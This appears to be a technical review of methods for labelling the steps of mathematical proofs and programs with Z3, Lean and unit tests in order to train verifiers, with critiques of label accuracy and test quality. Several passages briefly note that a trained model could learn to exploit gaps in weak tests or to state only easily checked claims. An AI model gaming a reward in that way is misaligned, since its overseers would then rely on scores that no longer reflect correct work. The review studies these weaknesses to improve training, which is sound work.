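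*Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the solver Z3 and Python programs instead of Lean, so it can cover logic puzzles and science questions as well as mathematics. In its opening example, Alice scores higher than Bob, Charlie lower than Alice, and Diana higher than Charlie. A model concludes that Diana scored higher than Bob. Z3 can show that this doesn't follow by finding a counterexample, such as scores of 4 for Alice, 3 for Bob, 2 for Diana and 1 for Charlie.

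They report that formal checks disproved 39.3% of steps in solutions with correct answers and 52.4% in solutions with wrong answers. The first figure is hard to believe as an error rate. If 39.3% of steps were wrong and the errors were evenly spread, only about 8% of five-step solutions would be free of mistakes. ProcessBench's expert annotators found no wrong step in 81% of the MATH solutions with correct answers. The models and problems differ, but many of the "disproved" steps were probably sound but had bad translations or missing premises.

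To prepare their training data, Cao and colleagues have Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a formal check for each part of a solution and predict the check's output. The system then runs the check and keeps the example if the output matches the prediction. The code may still test something other than the written step, because a match shows only that Claude correctly predicted what the code would do.

In a later analysis, they describe steps as proven correct when the solver returns "satisfiable". A satisfiable result shows only that a step is consistent with the premises. "Diana beat Bob" is satisfiable given the facts above, because Diana could have scored 5, but the facts don't imply it.

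The paper describes penalizing faulty steps, but none of these verdicts enters the reward directly. A solution gets 3 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, with adjustments for format, length and the number of tool calls. The trained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51.9% on six benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for a model trained on the same problems without formal code. The code can also calculate answers, so it isn't clear how much of this large gain comes from checking steps.

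Checking every step also did some harm. In an early version, each part of a solution had to end in a formal verdict. Asked for the smallest perfect cube that is the sum of three consecutive integers, the model wrote a confused Z3 program, got the verdict "disproved", rationalized the verdict and answered 81, which isn't a cube. The correct answer is 27 (8 + 9 + 10). Cao and colleagues then let the model calculate directly and use formal checks only where they seemed helpful, which improved its mathematics considerably.

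Two other proposals would reduce the need for translation. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) uses logic problems that state their premises in both English and formal logic. A verifier determines which intermediate conclusions the model may treat as established facts and which of its actions get credit during reinforcement learning. Since the premises are already formal, a translator can't distort them. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) suggests training models to state intermediate claims in a form that can be checked with little compute, even when the final answer doesn't require them. The model would then do part of the formalization as it writes, leaving less for a translator to interpret, but it could also learn to state only claims that are easy to check.

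## Pairing each sentence of a proof with a Lean step

Translating a finished solution into Lean causes many of the errors described above. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this translation by having a model write each sentence of a proof together with the Lean step that carries it out. Lean checks the formal steps, and each sentence takes the label of its Lean step. A verifier then trains on the labelled sentences, without the Lean steps. The theorems come from collections that already state them in Lean, so nobody has to formalize the problems either.

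### Writing both versions at once

One proof in the dataset shows that 2t ≤ 1 + t² for every real number t. Its four steps, with the sentences shortened, are:

| Sentence | Lean step |
|---|---|
| A square is never negative, so (t − 1)² ≥ 0. | `have h1 : (t - 1) ^ 2 ≥ 0 := sq_nonneg (t - 1)` |
| Expanding gives (t − 1)² = t² − 2t + 1. | `have h2 : (t - 1) ^ 2 = t ^ 2 - 2 * t + 1 := by ring` |
| Therefore t² − 2t + 1 ≥ 0. | `rw [h2] at h1` |
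| Rearranging gives 2t ≤ 1 + t². | `linarith [h1]` |

The model (Claude Sonnet 5 for most theorems) receives only the theorem's statement and writes the whole proof in one attempt, without any output from Lean. Its instructions require each sentence to describe exactly what its Lean step does. The sentences must also read as a complete proof on their own and never mention Lean.

Hiding Lean's output keeps the model's mistakes in the data. A model that could read the error messages would fix the failing step or give up, and the verifier would have few wrong steps to learn from. For Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues rejected having a model insert errors into correct proofs, because these errors may not resemble the mistakes that models actually make. In LeanPRM, the model always tries to prove the theorem, and many of the theorems are too hard for it.

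Some of the resulting mistakes are still easy to spot from the wording, without checking the mathematics. One theorem states that for any bound N there is a number n larger than N with a certain divisibility property. The model picks n = 1 in step 2, and in step 4 it writes that this choice is the weak point of the argument. A verifier could label step 4 from that remark alone. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues remove incorrect proofs whose failing step contains phrases such as "does not follow", but this proof passed the filter. Step 2, where the proof goes wrong, is labelled "correct" because choosing 1 is a legal Lean step, like `use s` in the proof about even numbers.

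### Separating mathematical errors from formal ones

As with translated solutions, Lean may reject a step only because the Lean code is bad. A second model call reads the statement, the steps and Lean's output, and returns one of four verdicts:

- **Correct:** Lean accepted the proof, and the sentences match it.
- **Mathematical error:** the model names the first failing step and the type of error.
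- **Syntax error:** the model gets one attempt to repair the Lean code without changing the mathematics, and the proof stays only if Lean then accepts it.
- **Discard:** the statement is ill-posed, the output is malformed, or the sentences and the Lean code describe different mathematics.

The labels follow the first-error rule. If a proof simply stops too early, its last step counts as the first error.

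The model also assigns each error to one of ten classes. Six are mathematical: unjustified assumptions, invalid inequality bounds, wrong examples or constructions, missing cases, false algebraic identities, and mistakes in divisibility or modular arithmetic. The other four are mostly errors in the Lean code, such as a rewrite in the wrong direction or an automatic tactic that can't close its goal.

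A proof that 2ᵈ − 1 divides 2ⁿ − 1 whenever d divides n shows why the formal classes are a problem. Its third step correctly uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, but the Lean line refers to the library lemma in a form that the installed version of Mathlib doesn't accept. The second model classed this as a misapplied theorem, so the sound third step and the two after it all received the label "incorrect". Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore removed every proof whose first failure fell into a formal class:

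| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Distinct theorem statements | about 17,800 |
| Statements with a labelled proof | 13,940 |
| After wording filters and removal of duplicate and empty proofs | 13,007 |
| After removal of formal failures | 10,634 |

The final set has 6,370 correct and 4,264 incorrect proofs, with 152,005 step labels, or about 14 per proof. Most of the incorrect proofs (93%) come from NuminaMath, and most of the correct ones (75%) come from Lean-Workbook. A verifier could learn to guess the label from the style of the theorem, so proofs are repeated in the training data until each source contributes as many correct proofs as incorrect ones.

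The checks for placeholders are looser than Lean's documentation recommends for AI-written proofs. At least one of `sorry`, `admit` (another placeholder) and `native_decide` (a tactic that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel) appears in 605 of the proofs. A text search found only one training proof with an explicit `sorry` among those labelled correct, but nobody listed each proof's axioms or otherwise checked for placeholders hidden in the results it depends on. Listing the axioms would have revealed any such placeholders.

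### How many of the errors are real

To check the labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues ran two audits with Claude Opus 5 as the judge. In the first, Claude read 100 proofs drawn from the pool as it was before formal failures were removed. It did not see the labels, and it named the first incorrect step in each proof, if any. It gave usable answers for 99 proofs, finding an error in one of the 52 labelled correct and in only 27 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

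The second audit covered single steps. For each of six error classes, the judge read 30 steps flagged as the first error and decided whether each was true and adequately justified.

| Class of first error | Type | Flagged steps judged sound | Share of incorrect proofs before filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rewrite direction | Formal | 28 of 30 | 2.7% |
| Misapplied theorem | Formal | 26 of 30 | 9.2% |
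| Other | Formal | 26 of 30 | 9.5% |
| Misused automation | Formal | 23 of 30 | 13.4% |
| Unjustified assumption | Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 21.3% |
| Invalid inequality bound | Mathematical | 13 of 30 | 11.3% |

The formal classes clearly had to be removed, but the mathematical classes were kept. In the two largest of these, the judge found 43% of the flagged steps sound. These two classes account for about half of the incorrect proofs in the final set, so even if the other four mathematical classes had no labelling mistakes, more than a fifth of the incorrect proofs would have their first "incorrect" label on a sound step. If the other four have the same error rate as the two audited classes, the figure is 43%. Only 60 steps were audited, so sampling error alone means the 43% could be anywhere from about 32% to 56%.

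The first-error rule spreads each of these mistakes to every later step. The "correct" labels are much more reliable, since Lean has accepted the whole formal proof and only a mismatch between the sentences and the Lean code could make them wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that most of the sound steps in the mathematical classes failed for formal reasons. These cases are probably hard for the second model to tell apart, because a tactic that is too weak to prove a true claim and a claim with no justification both leave Lean with an unproved goal.

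The judge is from the same model family as the models that wrote the proofs, and it may have missed real errors. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven model judges with human experts on university-level proofs and found several too lenient. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, gave scores up to 0.18 higher than the experts did on a scale from 0 to 1. In Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own solutions than in the other two models' solutions. If Claude Opus 5 is similarly lenient, the negative labels are more accurate than the audit suggests. But in the second audit the judge was told that a proof checker had flagged the step, which should have made it more likely to find fault. An audit by mathematicians of a hundred or so flagged steps would give a much better estimate.

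### The reward

The verifier reads a theorem and the numbered sentences, writes out its reasoning, labels each step, and gives an overall verdict. It trains by GRPO, with eight responses per proof. Let R_c be the fraction of the correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R_i the fraction of the incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. Each is 1 if there are no such steps. The reward is:

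r = 0.7 × R_step + 0.3 × (1 if the verdict is right, otherwise 0)

For a proof with an error, R_step = R_c × R_i. For a correct proof, R_step is 1 if the verifier accepts every step and 0 otherwise. A response gets a reward of 0 if it is malformed or its verdict contradicts its step labels.

The paper's example is a six-step proof about a group, a set whose elements can be multiplied and inverted. Step 5 claims without justification that yxy⁻¹ = x, so steps 5 and 6 are labelled incorrect. The paper works out the reward for flagging only step 6, and the formula gives the others:

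| Steps flagged as incorrect | R_c | R_i | R_step | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | right | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 3/4 | 1 | 0.75 | right | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | right | 0.65 |
| All six | 0 | 1 | 0 | right | 0.3 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | wrong | 0 |

Because the two fractions are multiplied, a verifier that gives every step of such a proof the same label earns no step reward. But flagging the error one step too early lowers the reward by 0.175 here, and one step too late lowers it by 0.35. Whenever the error is in the second half of a proof, an uncertain verifier loses less reward by flagging too early than too late.

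### Comparison with human labels

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, once on LeanPRM and once on PRM800K's human labels, using the same method and 500 updates each time. They tested both trained models on LeanPRM-Bench, a held-out set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect proofs, and on four outside benchmarks.

Of the four, Hard2Verify has the standards closest to LeanPRM's. It uses 80 recent problems from ten mathematics competitions, and 78.5% of its solutions answer open-ended questions, where a verifier can't just compare the final answer with a known one. Its annotators marked a step incorrect if it used a result without adequate support or built on an earlier mistake.

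IMO-GradingBench tests how well models grade whole proofs. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 model-written proofs of 30 olympiad-level problems, and human experts graded each proof from 0 to 7. Models had to sort the proofs into four grades without a reference solution, and the best, o3, got 54.0% right. The LeanPRM experiments count only fully correct proofs as correct, which is about 30% of them.

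PRMBench consists of solutions into which a model has inserted errors. The last column of the table below gives the range for four commercial models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5), which had the same instructions but no special training.

| Benchmark | Measure | Untrained | PRM800K | LeanPRM | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanPRM-Bench | Proofs with every step label right | 48.2 | 60.3 | 74.7 | 71.7–80.3 |
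| Hard2Verify | Balanced accuracy on whole solutions | 37.1 | 63.1 | 72.8 | 81.0–86.0 |
| IMO-GradingBench | Balanced accuracy on whole proofs | 53.8 | 57.0 | 66.4 | 80.7–85.4 |
| PRMBench | Accuracy on the first error | 42.5 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 47.1–48.6 |
| ProcessBench | F1 for the first error | 74.3 | 83.0 | 74.9 | 79.8–84.9 |

LeanPRM outperforms the model trained on human labels on four of the five benchmarks. Its 14.4-point lead on LeanPRM-Bench is the least informative, because those proofs come from the same pipeline as the training data. Its leads of 9.7 points on Hard2Verify and 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench are better evidence that the verifier learned something general. Practice at mathematics doesn't explain these two leads, since a third model, trained to solve problems rather than to check proofs, scored below the untrained model on every outside benchmark.

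The two large gains on outside benchmarks are both for judging whole proofs. When the verifier must locate the first error, LeanPRM leads by 4.1 points on PRMBench but trails by 8.1 on ProcessBench, where it barely improves on the untrained model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on LeanPRM also left its ProcessBench score almost unchanged, at 79.3 compared with 79.5. The evidence that step labels from Lean teach a verifier to reject bad proofs is therefore stronger than the evidence that they teach it to find errors in other people's proofs.

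Some of the improvement over the untrained model also comes from better formatting. The untrained model's balanced accuracy on Hard2Verify was 37.1%, below the about 50% expected from guessing, because an unreadable response counts as wrong.

### The role of labelling conventions

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of the gap on ProcessBench to a difference in what counts as an error. LeanPRM marks the first unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the solution's validity. If a solution states a true fact without proof in step 3 and contains a real mistake in step 6, a verifier trained on LeanPRM should flag step 3, and its answer will be scored as wrong on ProcessBench.

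They support this with three checkpoints from a longer training run, in which the number of flags before the reference step rose from 158 to 236 to 379. This fits their explanation, but mislabelled training data would have the same effect, because a verifier trained on many sound steps labelled "incorrect" will also flag sound steps too early. The reward also penalizes early flags less when the error comes late. The paper suggests reading a sample of the early flags, which would help to separate these causes. PRM800K also has an advantage on ProcessBench unrelated to conventions, because the two use similar problems and short solutions.

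People disagree about where an error is even when they follow the same written rules. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had six annotators look for the first false step in solutions to hard physics questions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. They disagreed most about how to treat exploratory reasoning, such as trying an approach and then dropping it. The paper's final rules, like those of ProcessBench, don't count a plausible claim as false just because its proof is missing. Scores for finding the first error therefore partly measure whether a verifier has learned the benchmark's conventions, while verdicts on whole proofs depend less on those conventions.

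### Choosing among proofs of the same problem

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also tried best-of-16 selection on IMO-GradingBench, picking one proof at random from those the verifier accepted. The chosen proof was correct 35.9% of the time with the LeanPRM verifier, 33.2% with the PRM800K verifier, which accepted about 79% of all proofs, and 32.4% when picked at random from all 16. LeanPRM's gain over random choice is about one problem in 30.

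This is less than the verifier's balanced accuracy of 66.4% would suggest. If it were right on 66.4% of both correct and incorrect proofs, about 46% of the proofs it accepted across the whole benchmark would be correct. Part of the difference must come from problems with few or no correct proofs, where no verifier can help much. The verifier may also be partly recognising hard problems. Luong and colleagues found fewer correct proofs for harder problems, so a verifier can score well by rejecting most proofs of a hard problem, even if it can't tell which of them are correct.

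Such shortcuts can work surprisingly well. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a rule that rejects a proof if the problem contains the word "triangle" and accepts other proofs only if they contain a dividing line of three hyphens. The rule correctly classified 65% of the proofs in one test set.

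They also trained a verifier on human judgements of proofs. Its F1 score for judging proofs rose from 37% to 69%. But on problems with a known final answer, the share of accepted solutions that were correct rose only from 60.4% to 62.6%, a difference small enough to be noise. They suspect the verifier had mostly learned to be stricter and to recognise badly written proofs. LeanPRM's gains on whole proofs could have a similar cause.

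### Twenty-six disputed proofs

All four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. A 4-billion-parameter verifier from the longer training run, which used a different mix of data, exactly matched the benchmark's labels on 8 of the 26. The paper prints two of these eight proofs, and they suggest that the small verifier is not detecting errors that much stronger models miss.

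One of them contains 19 steps and stops before reaching its conclusion. The benchmark marks step 19 as incorrect, although that step only introduces the letter S for a sum. The pipeline's second model had an explicit instruction to label unfinished proofs this way. The verifiers' instructions omit this convention, so only a verifier trained on such labels could be expected to follow it.

The other proof concerns 1,985 different whole numbers with no prime factor above 23, and must show that the product of some four of them is a fourth power. For each number, it records whether the exponent of each of the nine possible primes is even or odd, which gives 2⁹ = 512 possible patterns. The product of two numbers with the same pattern is a square. Step 5 uses induction to conclude that n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. The benchmark marks this step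 as the first error because the count is unjustified.

But the argument in step 5 is sound. As long as more than 512 numbers remain, two of them share a pattern, so one can set that pair aside and repeat. The mistake is in step 6, which replaces the pairs with the set of square roots of their products and assumes that there are as many roots as pairs. Two pairs can share a root, as 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 do. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both correctly placed the first error at step 6. The Lean code for step 5 already uses a set of roots, so it probably contains a flaw that its sentence doesn't. If so, the label is correct for the Lean step but not for the sentence.

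The four commercial models scored between 71.7% and 80.3% on LeanPRM-Bench, which may therefore be close to as high as a good judge could score. If 43 of the 100 incorrect proofs had their first "incorrect" label on a sound step, as the audit would suggest, a perfect judge would match every label on only 157 of the 200 proofs, or about 78%. This is a rough estimate that depends on the judgement of another Claude model.

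The small verifier mislabelled 12 of the 128 proofs that all four commercial models labelled correctly. In one of these, it accepted a false algebraic identity, which Lean had rejected by expanding both sides.

### The missing control

The comparison with PRM800K doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from Lean. Besides their labels, the two datasets differ in their problems, the models that wrote the solutions, and whether the text is a proof or a calculation with a final answer. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues point out that they did not train a verifier on the same proofs with labels from a model judge. Without that control, LeanPRM's advantage could come largely from training on proofs.

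Some evidence suggests that model-judged labels on proofs also work well. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected five judgements of each proof from three models and kept only the proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked samples from 30 groups of proofs, each with its own source, prompt and model, and accepted 18 groups. In those 18, the labels agreed with the human checkers 94.3% of the time on average. Training on about 20,900 proofs raised an 8-billion-parameter verifier's score from 71.6% to 76.8% on the researchers' own test set and from 59.3% to 67.5% on an outside benchmark.

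These results aren't directly comparable with LeanPRM's, because the labels cover whole proofs and the models and tests differ. The 94.3% is also higher than it would be across all proofs, because it covers only those on which the judges agreed, in groups that had already passed the human check. Still, the checking took less than 100 hours of human work, so Lean is not the only way to label proofs with little human effort.

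With a reference solution, a verifier may not need special training. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had models grade 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench using reference solutions and counted grades of 6 and 7 as passes. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the human pass or fail decision on 85.5% of the proofs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 84.0%. Failing every proof would have scored 71.5%. The open model GPT-OSS-120B did about as well as both for less than a fifth of a cent per proof. New theorems have no reference solution, so a judge has to rely on the proof alone.

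The control would be simple to run, because Claude Opus 5 could label all 10,264 training proofs the same way it labelled proofs in the first audit. A third verifier could train only on the proofs where Lean and the judge agree, much as Zhang and colleagues combined rollouts with a judge. In the first audit, that rule would have kept 51 of the 52 proofs labelled correct and at most 27 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

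## Testing parts of a program

A Lean proof is already divided into tactics, but an ordinary program has no equally obvious steps. Lines are the simplest choice, but they are hard to check individually. For example, whether `return 5` is right depends on what the surrounding function should return. A block, such as a loop, does more than a line but usually has no inputs and outputs of its own. A function has both, so a test can call it and check the result.

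In *FunPRM*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026) therefore prompt models to write programs as several functions, each with a short description, and score the program function by function. They note that scoring by line can mean hundreds of steps per program. In *Reasoning Through Execution*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2025) use a larger unit, treating a whole attempt, with its reasoning, code and test results, as one step in a search for a better program.

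### What a test shows

The program below computes the cost of an order in whole dollars. Shipping should be free for orders of $50 or more and cost $5 for all others.

```
def subtotal(prices):
    return sum(prices)

def shipping(amount):
    if amount > 50:          # should be >= 50
        return 0
    return 5

def total(prices):
    amount = subtotal(prices)
    return amount + shipping(amount)
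```

A unit test runs part of a program on a chosen input and asserts what the result should be:

| Assertion | Result |
|---|---|
| `shipping(20) == 5` | passes |
| `shipping(80) == 0` | passes |
| `shipping(50) == 0` | fails, because the function returns 5 |

`shipping` is labelled "correct" with only the first two assertions and "incorrect" once the third is added. One failed assertion is enough to show that the function is wrong, as long as the assertion is right. Passing every assertion doesn't prove the function correct, because it may still fail on an untested input, but the methods below all label such a function "correct".

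Tests of the whole program can miss the same error. Both `total([10, 10]) == 25` and `total([30, 50]) == 80` pass, because only an order of exactly 50 gives a wrong total.

Assertions can be wrong too, especially if a model wrote them. *BACE* (2026), a system that generates code and tests together, distinguishes three misleading kinds of pass: correct code on a broken test, incorrect code on a valid test, and incorrect code on a broken test. If a model wrote the assertion `shipping(50) == 5`, the faulty function above would pass it and a correct one would fail.

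### How often tests give the wrong label

MBPP, a popular set of short Python problems, has about 3 tests per problem. MBPP+ adds about 105 generated tests to each. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards from the original tests and, separately, with rewards from the extra tests. An audit covered all 2,821 rewarded solutions that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because of problems with the extra tests.

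Such errors don't average out over training, because the same wrong program passes the same weak tests every time. Even so, the model trained on the weak tests finished only 0.2 percentage points behind on new problems. It already made the same kinds of mistakes before training, and they did not become more frequent. The experiment covered 400 training steps, so a larger model, or one trained for longer, might still learn to exploit the gaps in the tests.

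Tests for larger software projects can also reject correct fixes. SWE-Gym is a collection of tasks in which a model fixes a reported problem in a real project and gets a reward if its fix passes hidden tests. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used two models to examine each assertion in the tests, then ran code to confirm every suspected error. In 55% of 2,001 tasks, a test rejected a fix that followed the problem report, for example because the test called a private method that the report never mentioned.

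They also found that 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong. Two people checked 15 of these, and one judged 10 to be wrong and the other 12, so the figure may be somewhat too high. It could also be too low, because the method misses incomplete fixes and left another 37% of the passing patches undetermined.

In this experiment, overly strict tests did more measurable harm than tests that accepted wrong patches. Models trained after Zhang, Xu and colleagues had repaired or removed the tasks with overly strict tests scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two outside benchmarks. Adding tests to catch wrong patches had no detectable effect, but the new tests caught only a quarter of those patches.

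Adding tests can also make labels worse. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) describes generated tests that exposed wrong programs but also rejected most correct ones, because the inputs were so large that the programs timed out. Other generated tests used inputs the problem statement ruled out.

### Labelling functions with STEP-KTODER

STEP-KTODER, a method from Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, labels each function of a program with its own tests. It has four stages:

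1. A 32-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder, rewrites a known correct solution as several functions. The rewrite stays only if it passes the problem's original tests.
2. The same model proposes four to six inputs for each function. Running the reference function on these inputs gives the expected outputs. Tests stay only if they run, call the function, check its output and pass on the reference.
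3. The model in training receives the reference program without the function bodies and fills them in. It does this eight times per problem.
4. Each function it wrote replaces its counterpart in the reference program, one at a time, and the function's tests run.

In the shipping example, the candidate's `total` would run with the reference version of `shipping`, so the boundary error would not affect its label. FOVER isolates each step in Isabelle similarly, by putting `sorry` in all the others. Labels from running each function inside the reference program agree 89.4% of the time with labels from running it inside the candidate's own program, so the choice of surrounding program makes a modest difference.

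Of about 14,000 testable functions, 83.2% kept at least one valid test, averaging about 5.5 each. The rest get no label. The first stage loses more data. It succeeded on 89% of the suitable problems from APPS, one of the two source collections, but on only 44% of those from TACO, the other. Easy problems therefore dominate the training set.

### The step loss

Training uses Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single outputs marked good or bad. STEP-KTODER applies it both to the whole program and to each labelled function. For function i, let rᵢ be the logarithm of how much more likely the function's text is under the model in training than under the original model, given everything before it. With Nechnech and colleagues' settings, the function's loss is:

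- 1 − σ(0.1 × (rᵢ − c)) if it passes its tests
- 1 − σ(0.1 × (c − rᵢ)) if it fails

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and c is a baseline that estimates how far the model has moved from the original overall. The step loss adds up the losses of the labelled functions and divides by the number of functions in the program, n:

step loss = (1/n) × Σ lossᵢ

total loss = outcome loss + step loss

The outcome loss has the same form, with one label and one r for the whole program.

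If c = 0, a failing function has a loss of 0.55 when r = 2 and 0.45 when r = −2, so training makes that function less likely. For a passing function, the two values swap. If the shipping program fails its tests, the outcome loss makes all three functions less likely, while the step loss makes only `shipping` less likely and makes the other two more likely. A program with fewer than two labelled functions uses the outcome loss alone, because a single function label adds little to the program's label.

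### Results

The gains are largest on the two hardest of the seven benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt.

| Model | Benchmark | Untrained | KTO, outcome only | STEP-KTODER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | BigCodeBench Hard | 5.4 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | LiveCodeBench | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1 | 11.5 | 12.8 |
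| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | LiveCodeBench | 10.0 | 11.6 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | BigCodeBench Hard | 10.8 | 12.2 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | LiveCodeBench | 12.7 | 12.7 | 13.1 |

Nechnech and colleagues quote relative percentage gains. Their "+11.3%" over KTO for the 3B model on BigCodeBench Hard is a rise from 11.5% to 12.8%, or 1.3 percentage points. Their "+26.7%" over the untrained model is 2.7 points. BigCodeBench Hard has 148 problems, so the 3B model solved two more than it did with KTO, and each of the other models solved one more.

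The effect does seem real for the 3B model. Over three training runs, STEP-KTODER averaged 12.8% on BigCodeBench Hard, compared with 11.3% for KTO, and 12.3% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 10.9%. It scored higher than KTO in every run on both benchmarks. On the other five benchmarks, the averages differed by at most 0.2 points.

Trained on function labels alone, without the outcome loss, the 3B model scored 10.0% and 11.2% on the two hard benchmarks, below KTO on both. One reason is that a wrong program can pass all its function tests. In a problem about pairing shoes, the candidate program checked whether sizes were unique instead of comparing the left sizes with the right ones. Every function still passed, because the only surviving test for the main function used an empty list.

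### When a program passes but one of its functions fails

The opposite conflict is common. In it, the program passes its tests but one of its functions doesn't. Nechnech and colleagues count 1,194 such conflicts in the data for the 1.5B model, 1,397 for the 3B model and 1,428 for DeepSeek-Coder. If each comes from a different program, they affect about a fifth of the model-written programs in each training set.

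Some tests of individual functions expose real bugs. One problem asks for the shortest schedule for a list of tasks, with a minimum gap between identical tasks. The candidate's function ignored the total number of tasks, and the schedule can't be shorter than that. For the list A, A, B, B, C, C and a gap of one slot, the standard formula without this lower limit gives 5 slots, although six tasks need at least 6. The function's tests caught this mistake, which the problem's own tests had missed.

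When Nechnech and colleagues left conflicts out of the step loss, the 3B model's scores fell to 11.5% on BigCodeBench Hard and 11.9% on LiveCodeBench, about the same as with KTO. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from the conflicts. That makes sense in principle, since a label that agrees with the outcome mostly repeats it. But the drop is about two problems on each benchmark and appears to come from a single run.

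Other conflicts may come from bad tests. The instructions for writing tests ask for edge cases such as empty lists and negative numbers, and whatever the reference function does with them counts as correct. For example, the reference version of `shipping` would return 5 for an amount of −1, so a candidate that raised an error would fail that test, even though no order has a negative total.

The way the training set was built makes this more likely. For each problem, Nechnech and colleagues kept at most one passing candidate and preferred those with no failing function. A conflict therefore remains in the set only if every passing attempt among the eight had a function labelled as failing. The model may have repeated the same bug each time, or a test may require something the problem doesn't mention. Reading a sample of the conflicts would show which explanation is more common.

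### How accurate the function labels are

The best evidence for the labels comes from repairing programs. Nechnech and colleagues took failing programs that contained both passing and failing functions, and replaced some of the functions with their reference versions:

| Functions replaced | Programs that then passed |
|---|---|
| Those that failed their tests | 74.9% |
| The same number, chosen at random | 32.9% |
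| The same number that passed their tests | 1.2% |

In failing programs, the "incorrect" labels usually mark the actual fault. The experiment provides no evidence about conflicts, because the programs with conflicts already pass.

In a second check, they made about 28,000 small changes to the reference functions, such as reversing a comparison or altering a constant, and the tests rejected 92.6% of the changed functions. This figure probably overstates how well the tests catch subtle mistakes. Changing `>=` to `<` in `shipping` makes the function fail at almost any amount, whereas changing `>=` to `>` affects the result only when the amount is 50.

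### Running the tests or asking a model

Nechnech and colleagues also tried labels from GPT-5.4 mini, which received each function with its tests and predicted whether the function would pass. It correctly judged 94.1% of the functions that failed but only 52.2% of those that passed, so it rejected nearly half of the working functions. Weak judges of written mathematics tend to make the opposite mistake and accept almost everything.

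The overall agreement of 73.2% makes these labels look more accurate than they are, because it comes from a sample with about as many failing functions as passing ones. In the 3B model's training data, passing functions outnumber failing ones by about 2.5 to 1. At that ratio, agreement would drop to about 64%, and only 44% of the functions that the judge rejected would really have failed.

Training on the judge's labels lowered the 3B model's score from 12.8% to 9.5% on BigCodeBench Hard and from 12.7% to 11.2% on LiveCodeBench.

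This is a good reason to run tests when they exist, but it is a narrow evaluation of model judges. GPT-5.4 mini is a small model, and it had to predict the result of running code and give a one-sentence reason. A stronger judge that reasoned at length would probably do better. It might also be more useful for checking whether a function does what the problem requires, which a test can get wrong.

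### Earlier methods for single lines

Two earlier methods labelled lines instead of functions. *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes the first, which applies rollouts with hard labels to code. The method labels a program's opening lines as correct if any of up to 20 completions passes all the tests.

As in OmegaPRM, a binary search looks for the first line after which no completion succeeds, which takes fewer completions than checking every line. That line and all later ones get the label −1, and the lines before it get +1.

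As in mathematics, a program that can still be completed may already contain a mistake. Suppose the model has written `subtotal` and the faulty `shipping`, and has `total` left to write. It could write:

```
def total(prices):
    amount = subtotal(prices)
    return amount + shipping(amount + 1)
```

This program is correct for whole-dollar prices because the extra 1 cancels the boundary error. The faulty line `if amount > 50:` therefore gets +1, although `shipping` would fail a test at 50. If the test suite has no order of exactly 50, the ordinary version of `total`, without the extra 1, passes too.

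Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, define a suspicious line in an unfinished program as only a potential bug, because the rest of the program determines whether it causes a failure. They found that a correct completion is often still possible but that models of the time rarely wrote one. Reversing one operator in the opening lines cut a 2-billion-parameter model's success rate from 54.9% to 3.1%.

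Even such a low rate can produce many wrong labels, because one success in 20 attempts is enough for the label "correct". If every faulty opening had a 3.1% chance of success per attempt, 47% of them would be labelled correct. The true figure would be lower, since the successes are probably concentrated on a few easy problems, but a better model would find more ways around a bug.

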